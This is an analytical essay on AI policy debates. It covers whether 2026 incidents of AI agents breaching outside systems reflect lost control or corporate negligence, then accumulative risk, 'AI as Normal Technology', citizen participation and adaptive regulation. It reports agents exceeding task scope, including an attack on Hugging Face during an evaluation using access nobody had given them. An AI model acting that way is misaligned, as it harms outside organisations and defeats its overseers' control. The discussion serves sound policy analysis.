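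### Did the companies lose control or fail to take care?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. People who warn that AI could cause human extinction see these events as an early loss of control, in which capable systems pursued goals in ways their makers had not intended. Critics of such warnings see negligence by companies that tested powerful software without adequate precautions.

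Salvaggio had described the critics' view of such failures months before the incidents. He complained that nobody at a conference on AGI wants to discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose safety lagged behind its design and which led to changes in how companies built cars. He thinks describing a model as deceptive or scheming makes it sound powerful and hides the role of the company that set its goals. On this view, the remedy is ordinary product safety regulation, in which governments set standards for testing, make companies pay for damage and punish those that neglect safety.

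If nobody knows how to keep such systems under control, product safety rules won't be enough, because a company could follow every known precaution and still fail to control them. Fines would also do little about a disaster that left nobody able to collect them. The remedy would instead be to limit how capable the systems become, or to stop building them until researchers have solved the problem.

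To choose between these remedies, investigators would need to know whether standard computer security precautions would have prevented the incidents, and what happened after the companies made repairs. If competent repairs kept working in more capable models, negligence would be the better explanation. If new models kept getting around them, at careful companies as well as careless ones, the case for a loss of control would be much stronger.

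The evidence so far is mixed. Live Science reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra never exceeded the scope of its tasks in security evaluations, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in almost half of the test cases. If that is right, a company can make a more capable model better behaved. But OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials run by SemiAnalysis. The tests differ too much to compare the rates directly.

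The two explanations can both be true. A company would be negligent if it gave wide access to an agent that nobody knew how to restrain, and critics can hold the company responsible without denying that the agent is dangerous, because the difficulty of controlling it is what makes the company negligent.

### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

The agent incidents are hard to classify as either present harms or existential risks, because they affected real organisations and may also be early evidence about more dangerous systems. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the usual separation between the two is a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton made this separation when he said his concerns about existential risk "are different" from Timnit Gebru's concerns about ethics, which he did not consider existentially serious.

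Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Greenhouse gases pose a comparable danger, since each emission seems minor but together they change the climate.

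Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made it hard for people to agree on what is true. Insecure household devices give criminals a way into power grids, while widespread surveillance has weakened trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society is still coping with these problems when an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official statements ignore instructions or riot. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

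The harms in this story make one another worse. A country whose citizens trust its emergency broadcasts would recover more easily from the same blackout. Someone who fights disinformation to protect elections may therefore also make a catastrophe less likely, and a foundation that funds this work does not have to choose between reducing present harms and reducing future ones.

The example is less convincing about the final collapse. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the shock in her story is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a disaster anywhere. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show how quickly a crisis can spread, but it also showed that societies can recover from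 a worldwide shock. She needs to explain why they could not recover in her story. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet use the theory to tell how close a society is to one.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every present harm adds to existential risk. Low pay for data workers in Nairobi is unlikely to bring down civilisation, but it still deserves attention, and critics would lose something if they had to present every injustice as a step towards extinction. Work on present harms and work on existential risk would also still compete to some extent for money and attention, because research on controlling a superintelligence does little to reduce surveillance.

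Even so, her distinction undermines any version of the distraction claim that treats present harms and existential risk as entirely separate subjects. It equally undermines the position of people who warn of extinction but dismiss bias or disinformation as minor. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI, comparable to controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. Mueller's field-specific rules could supply part of that network. But a regulator of medical AI would have no reason to notice that hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on the same few models, so someone would also have to watch for dangers that cross from one field to another.

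## What do critics propose in place of the two futures?

Critics who reject both abundance and extinction as guides to policy have proposed four alternatives. One is to treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that will take decades to spread. The others are to involve more people in imagining the future, to let communities lead research and refuse systems they don't want, and to regulate by trial and correction. All four would help a government deciding whether to use an AI system. They would help less with what AI companies do in their own laboratories, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

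### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control by familiar methods, and that nobody should think of it as a separate species. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

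Their argument depends on separating several stages of progress. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and eventually whole industries reorganise their work around them. The first stage can move very fast, while the last takes decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

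Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, offered a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because developers could not let unlimited numbers of unsafe cars practise on public roads.

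A technology can also have many users who use it only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are old, but the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still accepted this part of their argument in May, when American unemployment was below 5 percent and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

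If change is this slow, institutions have time to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to use that time to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. They sort the measures into four groups. Governments can protect foundations of democracy such as a free press, build up expertise and research, and set up practical defences such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These three would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth is to spread AI widely, for example through models that anyone can download. That would prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but it would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it cautiously and say governments should be ready to change course.

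They oppose nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that too many people already know how to build it, and that if most products depended on the same few models, a single flaw could affect them all. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent will find that principle hard to accept, because by the time every reasonable person agreed about the danger, it might be too late.

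Thompson disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk. He thought AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They would prefer to pay experts to find security flaws in the systems of hospitals and schools, and to screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully. But they conceded that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that governments have so far made little use of the time they have to build resilience.

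The year's events also exposed a gap in the original argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, and that people would trust a system with important tasks only after it had performed well on minor ones. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted them, using access nobody had given them. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI agents could still be attacked by one next week. Deployment can also be faster than it was for electricity, because a company that runs a shared model can change it for every customer overnight, while Edison could not replace the motors in every factory at once.

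Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised their views on safety. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter in September, they agreed with security specialists that OpenAI had taken inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. They added that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem that will take continued investment as the agents improve. They want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how AI companies run themselves as an important way to slow frontier AI development. Unlike the argument about slow adoption, these proposals would affect what happens inside AI laboratories.

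Narayanan (2026) said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework was correct and useful unless some discontinuity occurred, such as AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. He was not very worried about that possibility, but METR's later finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's research makes the condition more pressing.

Another objection is that economic measures leave out some of AI's most important effects. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she thinks the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The share of working hours that involve AI doesn't include a teenager's nightly conversations with a chatbot, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't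 give the teenager's parents more time to adapt.

### More people imagining the future

Sheila Jasanoff proposed another approach in 2003, six years before she and Kim wrote about nuclear power. She argued that governments rely too heavily on "technologies of hubris", such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which make officials confident about what they can measure and lead them to neglect the rest. Her alternative, "technologies of humility", consists of methods of making decisions that begin with the limits of what experts know. Officials would ask what a project is for, who might be hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know. At the hearings on Meta's power plants in Louisiana, the commissioners partly addressed who might be hurt and who benefits when they considered electricity bills. They had no authority to consider what the project was for, including whether anyone needed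 such a large campus for training AI.

Citizens' assemblies and juries are one way to put such questions to the public. Organisers recruit a group of ordinary people who roughly resemble the population, let them question experts over several days, and ask for recommendations. In November 2023, as ministers and company leaders met at Bletchley Park, the British campaign group Connected by Data brought together an 11-member People's Panel on AI. The panel recommended a global body of citizens, companies and governments to govern AI, a British system of governance in which citizens have a central role, and training to help people adapt to working with AI.

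Citizens can also give much more specific advice. In 2019, two 18-person juries in Coventry and Manchester considered whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, the jurors strongly preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they mostly gave explanations at least as much weight. This distinction is sensible because a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to challenge the decision, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly.

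Researchers can also look for futures that people imagine outside Silicon Valley. In *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, Hautala and Heino (2023) interviewed 35 people who worked on AI or robots, 26 in industry and other organisations and nine in universities. They asked each person to describe the best and worst futures and how a likely one might come about. They arranged the answers along three scales, each running from the best future to the worst.

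| Best future | Worst future | What practitioners on average thought likely |
|---|---|---|
| People live alongside AI and lead meaningful lives | AI controls and destroys people | Closer to the best |
| People and AI innovate together in a sustainable, democratic society | Inequality grows and people fear depending on technology | In between |
| A sustainable economy in which power is dispersed | An economy built on efficiency, with power concentrated in corporations | Closer to the worst |

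The practitioners were therefore fairly hopeful about the danger that dominates talk of extinction, but pessimistic about the one that critics of AI companies stress. This may be partly because they worked outside the few global corporations that lead AI development, which gave them reason to notice those corporations' power.

The study broadens the debate less than its setting suggests. The interviewees were technical experts, and only six of them were women. Hautala and Heino spoke to them in 2018 and 2019 and report that the interviewees did not foresee how quickly AI would develop, so some might be less hopeful today. Their governments also imagined much the same future as those of larger countries. Finland and Singapore both compared AI to electricity in their AI strategies and warned about falling behind, though Finland wanted AI in every sector, while Singapore picked particular activities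 such as freight planning and border control.

A weakness of all these exercises is that participants usually have no power over the companies. Neither OpenAI nor the British government had to follow the recommendations of the 11 people. Participation can also help a company by making a decision look democratic, as in Louisiana, where residents spoke at a hearing on a motion that the utility had drafted.

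Citizens have more influence when someone with authority has agreed in advance to consider their advice. Britain's data protection regulator helped commission the juries in Coventry and Manchester and used their findings when it prepared guidance on explaining AI decisions. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 changing the constitution to allow abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. An assembly on AI could similarly influence how a country's public services buy and use AI. It would have much less influence over a foreign company's research, unless the government was willing to keep that company's products out of the country.

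### Community-led research and the right to refuse

DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, would involve people much earlier, while researchers are still deciding what to study. They could also decide against building anything.

The Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR and two Berlin institutions launched in 2024, put workers in charge of researching their own workplaces. Fifteen people who label data or moderate content for technology companies, in countries including Kenya and Venezuela, chose the questions and presented the results in forms such as written reports, podcasts and films. Fasica Gebrekidan, who had moderated content in Nairobi, reported that the work had left many African data workers with mental health problems and drug dependency.

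The workers knew what to ask and their colleagues had reason to trust them, advantages an outside researcher would have struggled to match. The project thus helped reduce the secrecy that kept Kenyan workers' wages hidden. But publishing the findings does not raise anyone's pay, and 15 volunteers investigating their employers cannot establish how common a problem is across an industry with hundreds of thousands of such workers.

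The same problem of scale affects refusal. A community can turn away a camera system or a data centre, but the company may take it to the next town. The community cannot turn away a model that a company trains elsewhere and offers to everyone online. About 11,500 American film and television writers did win a right to refuse across their industry. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, they gained a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. They had a strong union, and the studios needed scripts. Companies can replace data workers much more easily, so those workers would probably need legal protection to win anything similar.

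It is also unclear who may refuse on a community's behalf. In Richland Parish, some landowners opposed the power plants for Meta's data centre, while teachers received bonuses from the data centre's tax revenue. Giving the community a veto would mean deciding which of these people could use it.

### Specific goals and adjustable rules

The fourth approach is to stop searching for one right vision of AI. In research, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals to the single goal of AGI. A hospital can check whether a tool for detecting sepsis works, as the failure of Epic's product showed, but nobody can check a promise of general intelligence in a similar way.

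Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments judge AI policies by their observed results. They criticize the EU's AI Act for sorting systems into risk classes in advance, because a system in a low class may still do harm when used in an unexpected setting. They would rather officials monitor systems in use and reclassify them when necessary. They also want governments to keep a public record of the good and harm AI systems have done, test policies in small pilots, and consult the public about the results.

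Oldenburg and Papyshev propose better ways for people harmed by AI to complain and obtain redress. They cite evidence that few AI incidents lead to compensation, and that any compensation usually comes under older laws, such as those on intellectual property. This may be the most useful part of their proposal, because it would have helped the people Michigan falsely accused of fraud even if no one had predicted the error.

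Oldenburg and Papyshev respond to the worry that endless pilots would paralyse government by pointing to South Korea, which acted quickly against COVID-19, introduced drive-through testing, and kept adjusting its measures as data came in. They also address the objection that a policy of doing whatever works could excuse an efficient but discriminatory system. They answer that practical rules can rest on firm principles, as in the EU's data protection law, which treats privacy as a fundamental right but leaves room for regular updates.

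The critics' proposals have more trouble with harms that nobody can undo. A government can learn from a mistake only if it survives, and people who warn of extinction think that losing control of a superintelligence would leave no second chance. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that officials can treat such scenarios as hypotheses to test. They point to the US nuclear regulator, which changed its rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and also estimates the probability of accidents that have never happened. They acknowledge that the comparison may not hold and leave the question open.

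The nuclear example partly undercuts their argument. An American power company needs a licence before it can operate a reactor. Nuclear regulation therefore combines permission in advance with learning from accidents, and any AI system that could do irreversible damage would seem to need both. Oldenburg and Papyshev accept precaution in principle, but they say little about how a government would identify the systems that call for it. The problem also applies to harms short of extinction. Louisiana, for example, can't try out seven gas plants for a year and then undo the decision to build them.

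Supporters of adjustable rules can reply that truly new dangers are rare. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description fairly well, since it was a cyberattack that existing security methods would apparently have stopped. It was also a failure that regulators could survive and learn from. But the argument allows for exceptions, and the case for acting in advance is about those.

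### A public agency considers an AI agent

The table compares the four proposals on a hypothetical case in which a company offers a state unemployment agency an AI agent that checks claims for fraud and can stop payments by itself. The answers are inferences from each proposal's general principles.

| Proposal | Who decides? | Over what? | What happens to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as normal technology | The agency, under rules on safety and liability | How quickly to adopt it and how far to trust it | It starts with minor tasks, and staff keep control of decisions to stop payments |
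| Wider participation | The agency, after a citizens' jury has advised it | What the agent is for, and who gains or loses | The jury hears from claimants and may suggest hiring more staff instead |
| Community-led research and refusal | Claimants and the agency's workers | Whether to have the agent at all | They study how earlier systems treated people, and may reject it |
| Pragmatic regulation | Officials, with public consultation | Whether to extend, change or end a trial | It runs on a small scale, with a public record of errors and compensation for victims |

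Michigan's MiDAS program would have done badly under any of these proposals. So many of its automated accusations were wrong that checking 100 by hand would have revealed the problem, but someone at the agency had to want to check. Claimants with a right to refuse the program would have had a much stronger motive to check it, which is a good reason to combine that right with a trial of the program.

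A more accurate agent would divide the four approaches. If it made mistakes in only 1 percent of cases, fewer than the staff did, Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to object to its gradual adoption, and a pragmatic regulator would probably extend the trial. Claimants might still refuse it because they did not want a machine to be able to cut off anyone's rent money. Better evidence about errors would not settle this disagreement about who should have the power to decide.

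### Are these proposals imaginaries too?

"AI as Normal Technology" is close to a sociotechnical imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview, and describe a future society in which people stay in charge and more and more of their work consists of controlling AI. Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, suggested that their label could become a catchphrase as influential as "surveillance capitalism". The paper's vision has not yet shaped institutions in the way that "atoms for development" shaped South Korea's, so it is better described as a vanguard vision. It is also less optimistic than most such visions, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring inequality as earlier technologies did.

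Calling AI "normal technology" has political effects of its own. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators in November, Audrey Watters (2026) extended the idea of refusal to the word "normal". A teacher who hears that AI is normal may conclude that using it is the default and that refusing needs special justification. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism, but they still predict that AI will spread, in the way electricity did.

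DAIR, too, has a vanguard vision. Jasanoff's technologies of humility are instead a procedure. A citizens' assembly that used them might produce one imaginary, or several if its members disagreed. Pragmatic regulation fits the definition least well, since its supporters refuse to commit to a particular future. They do picture a good government, one that gathers evidence and admits its errors, but a government could become like that without any advance in science or technology.
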